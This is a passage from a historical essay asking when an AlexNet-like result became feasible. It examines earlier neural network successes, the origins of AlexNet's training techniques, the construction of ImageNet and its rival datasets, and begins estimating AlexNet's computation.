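The error is zero only if the real text scores at least one point higher than the false version. After about four weeks of training on Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany. The group then trained for three more weeks with Reuters news added. Networks that started from the resulting numbers scored 88.7 on finding names and almost matched the conventional systems on two other tasks. They remained nearly four points behind on the hardest task, working out who did what to whom.

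Collobert and colleagues needed no GPUs or newly labelled data, but they had not yet clearly outperformed existing methods. Another NEC team had won the 2010 ImageNet contest with hand-designed features, so NEC employed both neural network specialists and a leading ImageNet team but did not combine them. At Brno University of Technology, Tomáš Mikolov trained recurrent networks to predict the next word of a sentence, and from 2010 these networks helped speech recognisers choose between similar-sounding phrases.

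A less famous case, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, is more relevant to AlexNet. In *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 1*, Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012) trained a plain network with four hidden layers to remove grainy noise from photographs. Their program made training examples automatically by adding noise to clean pictures, and the network learned to recover the originals. The pictures were 1.8 million photographs from ImageNet, whose labels the group ignored. They trained the network on an Nvidia C2050 GPU, which was more than ten times as fast as a four-core processor.

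The standard method, BM3D, was a carefully engineered program that finds similar patches within a picture and cleans them together. The network beat it on 92% of 2,500 test photographs. The average gain was small, at 0.29 decibels, or about 6% less squared error. But other researchers had estimated that almost no further gain was possible on some pictures, and on two of these the network improved by 0.3 to 0.4 decibels. BM3D was still clearly better on pictures with regular patterns, such as striped cloth.

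The paper dates from November 2012, but an earlier version had appeared the same year, so a group with no one from Toronto already had a GPU program for deep networks and more ImageNet photographs than the contest supplied. It trained all the layers at once, without pretraining. However, its network only handled small grey patches, which is far from recognising objects such as leopards.

### How independent were these successes?

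| Result | Group | Relied on GPUs? | Relied on new labelled data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road detection, 2010–2012 | Toronto | yes | yes, from maps |
| Merck contest, 2012 | Toronto | yes | no |
| ImageNet with DistBelief, 2011–2012 | Google and Stanford | no | yes, ImageNet |
| Handwriting contests, 2009 | IDSIA and Munich | no | no |
| Four language tasks, 2011 | NEC | no | no |
| Next-word prediction, 2010 | Brno | no | no |
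| Noise removal, 2012 | Max Planck, Tübingen | yes | no |

Five of the seven results came from outside Toronto, though Toronto influenced some of these groups. Collobert and colleagues, for instance, link their use of unlabelled text to Hinton's 2006 work. Toronto had the least influence on the handwriting and noise-removal networks.

No single new resource explains all seven results. Four did not use GPUs, and five did not use a new supply of labels. Neural networks were evidently improving for several reasons, including better designs and more patient training. But AlexNet needed both GPUs and a large new set of labels, and the only other result that relied on both was the road detector, from the same laboratory.

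Few of these results would have changed outsiders' minds on their own. The Merck contest had the best chance, at least among chemists, because it had an independent sponsor and hidden test answers, and the winner beat a method that the industry trusted. According to Sepp Hochreiter, a bioinformatics researcher in Linz, the win drew the attention of large drug companies, although the contest's datasets were unrealistically small. The win also reached the newspapers. Slides by Merck's Junshui Ma pair it with a *New York Times* headline of 23 November 2012, "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs". But vision researchers would have had little reason to care about a seven-point gain on molecular data.

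Google's result was also in object recognition, and the company's name would have drawn attention to it. But its gain on the 2009 ImageNet release was modest, its accuracy on the larger release was 16%, and the work was too expensive for other groups to check. The handwriting wins came in fair contests and by large margins, yet three years later most vision researchers still used hand-designed features. The language, road and noise-removal results show only that neural networks were becoming competitive in several areas.

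### Does hindsight pick the winners?

A sceptic could object that any list like this one is biased. Because deep learning later succeeded, people remember the contests that neural networks won and rarely write about the ones they lost. If researchers entered neural networks in a hundred contests, a handful of wins would mean very little.

Graves's results offer a partial check, because the book also reports the defeats. The networks won three of the five tasks in the table. Between three and eight groups competed in each, so if every group had an equal chance, we would expect about one win. Three is more than luck would usually give. In the pen-stroke contest, the company VisionObjects made about a quarter as many mistakes as Graves's networks and was also much faster. This was not necessarily a defeat for neural networks in general, since VisionObjects may have used them too.

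Researchers chose to publish some other defeats alongside better results. NEC's networks lost on all four language tasks until they also learned from unlabelled text, Google's narrowly lost on 10,000 categories without pretraining, and a network from Tübingen lost on striped cloth. Most other failed entries left no paper, so the rate of failure was probably higher than the record suggests.

This bias matters a great deal for judging how often neural networks beat other methods in those years, but less for judging whether other groups were close to AlexNet, because one group's failure does not change what another could already do. By 2012, researchers at Google and in Tübingen had each trained deep networks on more than a million ImageNet photographs.

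## Were the training methods ready earlier?

Google's network was much less accurate than AlexNet, even though Google's researchers had far more computing power than the Toronto team and used the same collection of photographs. The details of the method clearly mattered. If researchers had known all those details for decades, AlexNet could have appeared as soon as there were enough labelled images and fast enough chips, but if some were new in 2012, it could hardly have come much sooner.

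Most of the techniques in AlexNet were old. LeCun's group trained a convolutional network by backpropagation in 1989, and by 2010 researchers had tried nearly all the other techniques in some form. The main exception was dropout, which the Toronto group described in July 2012, three months before the Florence workshop.

### Convolution, pooling and distorted images

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a network that read digits from American postal codes. Its filters covered 5 by 5 pixels of a 16 by 16 image. Backpropagation set all of its weights, whereas in earlier work the group had chosen those of the first few layers by hand. Because each filter used the same weights everywhere in the image, the network's 98,442 connections needed only 2,578 separate parameters. The group wanted few parameters because a network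 with too many can overfit, meaning that it fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new ones.

Le Cun and colleagues trained a network to read digits, making thirty passes through 9,840 examples in about three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misread 3.4% of 2,707 new digits. They remarked that the training method had scaled up far better than results on small, artificial problems would suggest.

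After each convolutional layer, the 1989 network averaged the outputs in every 2 by 2 block, so a small shift in the image made little difference. AlexNet used max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value, so a strong match in one place isn't diluted. For outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 8, averaging gives 2 and max-pooling gives 8. Juyang Weng's Cresceptron, a vision network of 1992, already used max-pooling. AlexNet's only novelty here was to let neighbouring blocks overlap.

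Distorting images to get extra training data was also common by the late 1990s. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt added elastic distortions, which Cireşan's group later applied to its digits, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. Their program gave every pixel a random shift, smoothed the shifts so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and multiplied them by a constant. On MNIST, a plain network's error fell from 1.6% without distortions to 1.1% with rotation, stretching and similar changes, and to 0.7% with elastic distortions. A convolutional network's error fell from 0.6% with the simpler distortions to 0.4% with elastic ones.

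The Toronto team altered its photographs more simply, by storing them at 256 by 256 pixels, cutting out random patches of 224 by 224 and mirroring half of them. With about 32 × 32 possible patch positions and two orientations, each photograph had about 2,048 versions, though they all looked much alike. The team also varied the colours slightly, as a change of lighting would. This added no extra time, because the computer's ordinary processor prepared the next batch of images while the GPUs trained on the current one.

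### Rectified units and starting weights

Neurons in older networks usually applied tanh(x), which squeezes the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs into the range from −1 to 1. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of this function, 1 − tanh²(x). The slope is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.01 at x = 3, so when a neuron's sum is large, its weights hardly change. AlexNet used rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that apply max(0, x), which has a slope of 1 for every positive sum.

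Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese pioneer of vision networks, used the rectified linear function in 1969. Interest revived when Jarrett, LeCun and others reported in 2009 that a related function, the absolute value of tanh(x), worked well in convolutional networks. In 2010 Vinod Nair and Hinton used rectified units in the kind of network used for pretraining.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ranked rectified linear units as the most important unusual feature of their design. In their test, a four-layer convolutional network with these units reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster than the same network with tanh. They chose the best learning rate for each network, so the comparison was reasonably fair. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says that the size of the effect varies with the design. If AlexNet had also taken six times as long to train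 with tanh, each run would have taken about five weeks instead of five or six days, and the year of adjusting and retraining would have allowed about ten runs.

Another technique from 2010 set the size of the random weights with which training starts. If a neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with variance v, the variance of the sum is nv times that of the inputs. Over five layers, the signal's variance shrinks about a thousandfold if nv is 0.25 and grows about a thousandfold if nv is 4. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, at the University of Montreal, recommended giving the weights a standard deviation of √(2/(inputs + outputs)), a compromise that keeps both the forward signals and the backward error slopes at a steady size.

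AlexNet's designers didn't use Glorot and Bengio's rule. They drew all the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the rule gives about 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. They also added a constant of 1 to the sums in most layers, because a rectified unit whose sum is always negative has a slope of zero and never learns. For a similar network earlier that year, the Toronto group tried different standard deviations until one worked, which usually took only a few attempts. The rule explained why some deep networks had failed to train, but experimenters could find workable weights without it by trial and error.

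### Dropout

Training many large networks to average their predictions takes a lot of computation. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) describes a substitute that takes much less. Each time the program presents a training example, it switches off each neuron in certain layers with a probability of one half. A layer of N neurons therefore has 2^N possible versions, all sharing the same weights. After training, the program uses all the neurons but halves their outputs, which gives roughly the average prediction of all the versions.

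Dropout helped on every task in that paper, though by varying amounts. On MNIST, without distorted images or pretraining, it reduced a plain network's errors from 160 to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced them to about 110. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the error rate only from 16.6% to 15.6%.

The ImageNet result matters most for dating AlexNet. The Toronto group trained an early relative of AlexNet on a single GTX 580, using images from the 2010 contest. They measured top-1 error, the share of images for which the system's best guess is wrong.

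| System, on the 2010 contest's images | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Best entry in 2010 | 47.1% |
| Best published hand-designed system | 45.7% |
| Toronto network without dropout | 48.6% |
| Toronto network with dropout | 42.4% |
| AlexNet, one network | 37.5% |

Without dropout, the Toronto group's network did slightly worse than the 2010 winner. But that network also lacked two layers of 4,096 neurons that the version with dropout had, because those layers overfitted badly without dropout. The difference of 6.2 points between the two networks therefore reflects both dropout and the extra layers it made usable. The group also says it generally chose designs by how well they worked with dropout, which puts the network without dropout at a disadvantage.

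Without dropout, the team's entry might have had a top-1 error of about 45%, almost the same as the best hand-designed system. This rough estimate starts from 48.6% and subtracts the 1.7 points that AlexNet gained from a second GPU, then about two more that averaging five networks might have removed. More tuning might have produced a narrow win for the neural network, but sceptics could have ignored that much more easily.

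### What each part of AlexNet contributed

The Toronto team tested several other parts of its design by training versions with and without each one. One was response normalisation, which divides each neuron's output by a measure of how strongly neighbouring filters respond at the same place, so that strong responses suppress weaker ones. Another was the two-GPU design, which put half the filters on each card and exchanged data between the cards only in certain layers.

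| Part | Earlier use | Effect in the Toronto team's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network | 1989 | removing a middle layer raised top-1 error by about 2 points |
| Rectified units | 1969 | six times faster training on CIFAR-10 |
| Two GPUs | planned in Bonn in 2009 | 1.2 points lower top-5 error |
| Response normalisation | similar method in 2009 | 1.2 points lower top-5 error |
| Overlapping pooling | max-pooling by 1992 | 0.3 points lower top-5 error |
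| Patches and mirror images | distortions in the 1990s | prevented substantial overfitting |
| Colour changes | none cited | over 1 point lower top-1 error |
| Dropout | July 2012 | prevented substantial overfitting |

The figure for two GPUs is probably an underestimate. The one-GPU network had half as many filters in most layers but the full number in the last convolutional layer, so it was more than half the size of the two-GPU network.

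The three top-5 gains in the table add up to 2.7 points, but the combined effect of the three parts could be larger or smaller. If two parts partly do the same job, removing either one may hardly matter while removing both does serious damage. Separate gains can also overstate the combined gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation various improvements to language models saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9.

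Even so, 2.7 points is small compared with AlexNet's 8.7-point lead over the best published alternative on the 2010 test images. If the gains did add up, a network without these three refinements would still have been six points ahead, so none of them was essential.

Depth and some protection against overfitting seem much harder to do without. AlexNet had about fifty parameters per training photograph, and more than nine-tenths of those parameters were in the fully connected layers. The team reported substantial overfitting when it left out either dropout or the random patches. Rectified units were indispensable for a more practical reason, because without them the team would have had time for far fewer experiments.

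### The 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy tested how much later methods would have helped LeCun's group. He rebuilt the 9,760-parameter network from *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), which is closely related to the postal-code network described above. The original images are probably lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and, as in 1989, used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days in 1989. The error was 4.1%, compared with 5.0% in the original.

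He then added modern methods one after another.

| Network | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 23 | 4.09% |
| + modern measure of error | 23 | 4.38% |
| + modern training algorithm (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59% |
| + images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.59% |
| 1989 design with 50,000 training images | 100 | 2.74% |
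| All changes with 50,000 training images | not stated | 1.25% |

Changing the methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and adding data alone removed about a third. Karpathy seems to have tested every change on the same 2,007 digits, which may make the final results look slightly better than they are, but most of the differences are too large for this to matter much.

The largest improvement came from shifting the images by a pixel, which required no new theory. LeCun's group could have done it in 1989 if it had been willing to train for longer. Karpathy estimated that training with all the changes would have taken almost twelve days on the original workstation instead of three. He also concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would soon have run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

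Rectified units made no substantial difference to this small network's accuracy when Karpathy added them by themselves, so a researcher who had tried them in 1989 would probably have seen no reason to continue. Yet they made the larger CIFAR-10 network train six times faster. Although one test measured accuracy and the other speed, they suggest that a method's value can go unnoticed until networks are large enough to benefit from it.

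### Cheaper ways to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic that networks developed after 2012 needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They gave that accuracy as 79.1% of images with the right label among five guesses. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes required. By 2019, the total had fallen by a factor of 44.

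GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, already needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It used about 2.6 times as much arithmetic for each pass through the training images but needed only an eleventh as many passes. ShuffleNet later needed 25 times less computation than AlexNet, and Google's EfficientNet 44 times less. Hernandez and Brown credit several inventions for these gains, including batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's outputs within a standard range during training, and connections that let signals skip layers.

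The figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly during training often changed the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. The figure also leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown argue that this kind of first success may be a larger gain than all the later savings, because scaling up an older system to the same accuracy could have taken vastly more computation.

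AlexNet's methods were evidently far from the best possible, and better ones could have matched its results on much slower chips, but nobody had those better methods by 2012. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* describes a common pattern in which a new capability first takes a great deal of computation and refined versions then need much less. If discoveries usually come in this order, the efficiency gains of 2014–2019 are poor evidence that someone could have built an efficient AlexNet in 2005.

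The same caution applies to Malik's 2017 remark that "dropout is not so crucial any more". He cited batch normalisation as a newer way to control overfitting, but that method dates from 2015. In 2012 the known alternatives were distorted images, smaller networks and averaging. DanNet had used these with great success, but on easier tasks.

### Old ideas or new techniques?

One could argue that the ideas were old and lacked only scale. AlexNet's main structure was 23 years old, Cireşan's group had shown that plain backpropagation could train deep networks without pretraining, and Karpathy needed only small changes to update a network from 1989. The Toronto team wrote that its results kept improving as it made the network larger and trained it longer, and it expected further gains from faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone.

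However, several of the techniques that made such a large network practical became available only between 2009 and 2012, when researchers rediscovered rectified units, worked out why starting weights matter, wrote fast GPU programs for convolutional networks and invented dropout. A team given ImageNet and two GTX 580s in 2008, without knowledge of this later work, might well have trained a tanh network for a month and found that it did no better than hand-designed features.

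Recent studies of language models bear on this argument, although they concern a different task and far more computation. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the recurrent networks that preceded it. The recurrent networks needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Most other improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They estimate that two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation account for 88% of the progress they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated this figure from small networks to ones trained with vastly more computation, a weakness that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also points out.

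Others attribute most of the progress to data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), noting that recent models learn from text chosen and written to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with every combination of seven designs and seven collections of text. Between 2019 and 2025, better text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

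Better data cannot explain the gap between Google and Toronto, since both used ImageNet. But Patel and Han also suggest that new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computation usable, by preventing failures that occur only in big networks. AlexNet fits this account well. Rectified units made a large network trainable within days, dropout stopped it from memorising its examples, and splitting it between two cards got around each card's 3-gigabyte memory limit. These techniques were new solutions to problems that hardly anyone had faced, because few people had been able to train networks that large.

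### Did faster computers produce the methods?

If faster chips would have led to the training methods within a few years, then the methods were not a separate cause of AlexNet's timing.

The Toronto group's work is good evidence that graphics cards sped up the development of training methods. The group chose its network designs by testing many alternatives on images it had set aside, and it tried both rectified units and response normalisation on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network took about 90 minutes to train on a GTX 580, so one card could test sixteen designs a day. Cireşan's group had found such cards 10 to 60 times as fast as an ordinary processor, on which each test would have taken between 15 hours and nearly four days.

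In 2003, Simard and colleagues similarly noticed that they no longer needed many of the special tricks that had given neural networks a reputation for "black magic". Their computers were about thirty times as fast as those of eight years earlier, which let them train for hundreds of passes. They suspected that some of the tricks had existed only because computers were slow. Gundlach and colleagues draw a matching conclusion about language models, that an improvement which helps only at a large scale is hard to recognise without the computing power to test it there.

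Dropout fits this account less well. It does need a lot of computation, since it roughly doubles the number of training steps. The Toronto group trained its MNIST networks with dropout for 3,000 passes through the data, which would have taken 300 days at the speed of the 1989 postal-code network. But the experiment needed neither ImageNet nor a GPU. By the mid-2000s, a patient researcher could have run it on ordinary processors, and the drop from 160 errors to 110 would have been obvious. The idea did not depend on recent hardware either. Its inventors compared it to bagging, a 1996 method that trains many models on different random samples of the data, and to a theory about why organisms reproduce sexually.

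Dropout therefore seems to have arrived a few years later than it could have. It was developed in the same laboratory as AlexNet, whose team used it immediately. Other groups could read about it from July 2012, but a group trying to beat hand-designed features by a wide margin in 2010 or 2011 would have had to invent dropout or find another way to control overfitting in a very large network.

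## When was there enough labelled data?

AlexNet learned from nearly 1.3 million labelled photographs, and even with that many the Toronto team struggled to stop it from memorising them. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009, was the first public collection large enough. The web photographs and cheap online labour used to build it had been available for some years, so someone could probably have built a similar collection by about 2007, but hardly anyone thought it was worth doing.

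### How Li's group built ImageNet

As a graduate student, Li had built Caltech-101, a set of about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories, by checking Google image search results herself over a few months. According to Understanding AI, she noticed that vision algorithms did better with larger and more varied training sets. She then came across an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of objects, and decided to collect pictures of nearly every kind of object.

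In January 2007 Li became an assistant professor at Princeton. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) describes how Li got the office next to Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet. This database groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets from general to specific, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", "dog" and "mammal". Its roughly 80,000 noun sets gave Li a ready-made list of categories, with separate sets for different meanings of a word, such as the bank of a river and the bank that lends money.

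A few months into the project, a mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Many colleagues doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so many pictures. But Li had a senior ally in Kai Li (no relation), a Princeton specialist in computer systems, whose student Jia Deng did much of the work.

In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues describe building the dataset in two steps. They first sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the group also added words from the parent category ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of over 10,000 candidate pictures per category, most of them wrong. For mammals, about 26% of the candidates showed the right animal, ranging from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 1% for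 the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

The second step was for people to check every candidate. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, set out how long this would take:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 checks ÷ 2 checks per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

That figure assumes work around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, the task would take one person 83 years, and a team of twenty students more than four. The group also tried using algorithms for part of the selection. Li and Deng explain in *Where have we been?* that it gave this up because a collection picked by algorithms could be no better than the best algorithms of the time.

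The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Digitopoly's *A Review of Fei-Fei Li's Book The Worlds I See* (2024) credits one of Li's graduate students with suggesting it. Li's 2010 talk, the account closest to the events, dates the discovery to summer 2008, though some later accounts date the crowd work from 2007. Li's group had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries eventually took part.

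Some workers were careless, and others honestly disagreed. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a sample of pictures, and a program calculated how reliable each combination of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. The program then collected votes on every other picture until the result was reliable enough. A separate group of people checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled.

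Mechanical Turk cut the expected labelling time from more than 18 years to about two. Li remembers her laboratory spending those two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". In 2009 she moved to Stanford and took the project with her. That year's main computer vision conference, in Miami, accepted the ImageNet paper only as a poster, so the group could present it only to people who stopped to ask about it.

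Li started the contest in 2010 to attract more interest. The full collection was too unwieldy for dozens of teams to use, so the organisers picked 1,000 categories at random and replaced those that were too obscure. After the first two contests produced only small gains, Li began to wonder whether the project had been a mistake.

### Could another collection have done the job?

ImageNet had plenty of rivals, but each lacked something that a large network needed.

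| Collection | Images | Categories | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (2004) | about 9,000 | 101 | usually 15–30 training images per category |
| PASCAL VOC (2010 version) | 19,737 | 20 | too few images |
| LabelMe (2009 count) | about 30,000 | about 200 | users made up their own names for objects |
| Lotus Hill (2007) | 50,000, plus 587,000 video frames | about 200 | available only for purchase |
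| ESP game (from 2004) | millions | players' own words | only 60,000 images public |
| 80 Million Tiny Images (2008) | 80 million | about 80,000 | 32 by 32 pixels, 10–25% correct |
| ImageNet, first release (2009) | 3.2 million | 5,247 | about 600 images per category |

The first three datasets were far too small. Vision researchers respected PASCAL VOC, but a network of AlexNet's size would have memorised its photographs. Girshick's group later succeeded on PASCAL, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The size of LabelMe is uncertain. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* lists it as having hundreds of thousands of images, while Li and Deng count 37,000. In any case, only 85 kinds of object in LabelMe had more than 500 images each, compared with 6,570 in ImageNet by early 2010.

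Tiny Images had more than enough pictures, but most of the labels were wrong, and each picture had about a fiftieth as many numbers as AlexNet's input. Antonio Torralba and colleagues collected the pictures by sending WordNet's words to search engines, much as Li's group did, but they shrank the results and didn't have anyone check them. The wrong labels alone might not have ruled the collection out, since the Toronto road detector learned from maps that were often inaccurate.

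Deng and colleagues tested how much these faults mattered for simple methods that label a photograph by finding similar ones. Clean labels gave better results than unchecked ones. A method that used the details of full-size images, with only 100 per category, also did better than one that compared tiny versions of all the images available. This suggests that vast numbers of tiny pictures did not make up for the missing detail, though the two methods differed in more than image size.

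The ESP game is the most interesting alternative. Two players who could not communicate typed words for the same picture and scored when their words matched. People played for fun, so the labels were free. Deng and colleagues object that players tended to type general words such as "bird" rather than "sparrow", and that nobody knew which meaning of an ambiguous word they intended. These faults are serious in a dataset meant to cover all visible things. They matter less for testing whether a neural network can beat hand-designed features, because telling birds from dogs and cars in millions of ordinary photographs would have been a hard enough test. Whoever held the full collection might have been able to run such a test before 2009, but outside researchers could not.

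Web companies had even more pictures. By 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr had over 3 billion, many tagged by users, and search engines had indexed more. But the companies had no such advantage in reliable labels, as the mammal searches show. Google's researchers used ImageNet's labels when they tested their giant network on object recognition in 2011. They may have wanted to compare their results with published ones, but the choice also suggests that Google had no better labelled collection ready to use.

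### The earliest feasible date

Three things made ImageNet possible, and none of them depended on Li. People had put billions of photographs online, search engines could find them by keyword, and online workers would check them cheaply. Image search was good enough for Caltech-101 by about 2004. Amazon announced Mechanical Turk on 2 November 2005, according to KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure*, so the workers were the last of the three to become available.

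Mechanical Turk had been running for more than two and a half years when Li's group discovered it, though Li and Krishna (2022) call it a "fortunate coincidence" in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that Amazon had just released the service. The group then needed about five months to collect 3 million checked images, more than twice as many as the contest later used for training. A team with the same plan at the end of 2005 could have spent a year writing software and learning to catch careless workers, and still have had enough images for a contest in 2007. Mechanical Turk may have had too few workers in its first year to match its 2008 speed, but a team that wanted only 1,000 categories could have worked more slowly.

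A collection the size of the contest's may not have needed Mechanical Turk. The 19-year estimate was for 40,000 categories. For 1,000, the same formula gives 15 million seconds, or about 4,200 hours, which is roughly two people working full-time for a year. At $10 an hour, their wages would come to $42,000. The formula assumes two checks per second, which is very optimistic because it allows only a glance at each picture. At a fifth of that speed, the cost would be about $210,000, which a large company or a well-funded laboratory could still have paid in 2005.

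So labelled data was scarce partly because few people wanted it. In 2005 most vision researchers were getting publishable results from a few thousand photographs, and a laboratory would have had to know in advance that a million photographs in a thousand categories would be useful. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people saw little intellectual interest in collecting data. Li originally wanted to label tens of thousands of categories rather than 1,000, which made the project look impossible until she found crowdsourcing.

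The technology to build ImageNet was therefore ready by about 2007 at the latest, two years before the dataset came out. A well-funded laboratory willing to take the risk might have built a similar dataset in 2005 or 2006, but it is uncertain whether search engines could have supplied enough varied pictures for a thousand categories at that time.

### If Li had given up

Other researchers already had most of what ImageNet required. By 2008, Torralba's group had collected pictures for all of WordNet, and that same year Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth published a paper on using Mechanical Turk to label images for vision research. Anyone who kept Torralba's pictures at full size and paid Mechanical Turk workers to check them would have had something very like ImageNet. Combining the two methods is fairly obvious in hindsight, and both groups developed theirs without relying on Li's dataset.

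Li and Deng point out that the makers of LabelMe and Lotus Hill put their labour into detail, with outlines around each object, while ImageNet's makers put theirs into scale. Drawing an outline takes much longer than answering yes or no, so choosing detail keeps a collection small. The SUN collection of 2010 had 131,000 images. COCO, which also has detailed outlines, had about 328,000 in 2014, when ImageNet's effect on neural networks was already well known.

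Excluding ImageNet and the unchecked Tiny Images, the largest free collections grew from about 9,000 images in 2004 to 131,000 in 2010, doubling roughly every nineteen months. At that pace, a collection of 1.3 million images would have appeared in about 2015, six years after ImageNet. This forecast is crude because it rests on only two data points. 2015 is also probably too late, since the trend largely predates the use of paid crowds in vision research.

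Demand for labelled data would also have risen. By the end of 2011, Microsoft had shown that deep networks greatly improved results on a large speech benchmark, and Google was training an enormous network on video frames. Both companies could easily have paid for a million labels once they had a reason to. A delay of two to four years seems most plausible, so a comparable collection would have appeared between 2011 and 2013. Unless it had come at the start of that range, the Toronto team would have had nothing suitable to train on in 2011 and 2012.

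The ImageNet contest depended less on Li than collecting the data did. PASCAL VOC had run a yearly contest with standard tests since 2005, and the ImageNet organisers copied much of its design and launched their own in partnership with it. Someone else with a large new dataset would naturally have done the same.

The choice of 1,000 categories was luckier. Li reported in a 2010 talk that even a fairly simple conventional system took about one processor-year to train on 10,000 categories, and a better one took six. Few teams would have entered a contest on that scale. It would have been awkward for the Toronto team too, because at AlexNet's speed, ninety passes through the half of ImageNet's autumn 2009 release normally used for training would have taken nearly three weeks instead of five or six days. A contest with only 20 categories, on the other hand, would have resembled the existing PASCAL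 contest.

### Was ImageNet the missing ingredient?

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient", with good reason. Even its 1.2 million photographs were barely enough for their network, and the other public collections they could have used had only tens of thousands of suitable images. Another large set of clean, full-size, labelled photographs could have served instead of ImageNet, but none existed.

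It is less clear that labelled data was the only missing ingredient. Speech researchers had had large labelled collections since the 1990s, but deep networks did not outperform other methods there until 2011, so speech recognition, at least, must have lacked something else. Vision researchers had enough labelled data from 2009. If everything else had been ready by then, a network would probably have won the first ImageNet contest in 2010 or the second in 2011.

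The timing still supports a weaker version of the claim. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation had existed for twenty years when a dataset like ImageNet first appeared, and one won the ImageNet contest only about three years later. According to Hsu, Sutskever saw ImageNet as a chance to show that neural networks would keep improving with more data, but the project began only in 2011. The data had therefore been available for about two years before the Toronto team started, and the work itself took about one more.

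This three-year wait is better evidence of how rarely people tried deep convolutional networks on ImageNet than of how hard it was to make them work. Russakovsky and colleagues list 11 teams in the 2010 contest, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012. Only one of these 21 entries was a deep convolutional network trained by backpropagation, and it won by a wide margin. With a single attempt on record, the short wait is weak evidence that the methods were nearly ready in 2009 and that data had been holding them back.

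The lack of attempts is understandable. The dataset was first presented as a poster, and the established vision groups already had methods they knew how to improve. Neural network specialists mostly worked on digits, tiny photographs and speech, where they could test an idea in hours. Downloading more than a million photographs and writing software fast enough to train on them took a lot of work, and the benchmark was not yet important.

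More attempts would not necessarily have brought an earlier win. A team that entered a large network in 2010 would have had the photographs but not dropout, and the Toronto group's network, when trained without dropout, did slightly worse than the 2010 winner.

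## When was there enough computing power?

A single training run of AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ additions and multiplications. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have done that much arithmetic in days or weeks, and two gaming cards from late 2006 could have done it in under four weeks. So when there was enough computing power depends on who needed it, and the possible dates are about ten years apart.

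### Counting AlexNet's arithmetic

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have decimal places. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A neuron with 363 inputs needs 363 multiplications and about as many additions. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the number of neurons in every layer and the size of the filters, so one can count the operations for one image.

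| Layer | Neurons | Inputs to each neuron | Multiplications, each with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 290,400 | 363 | 105 million |
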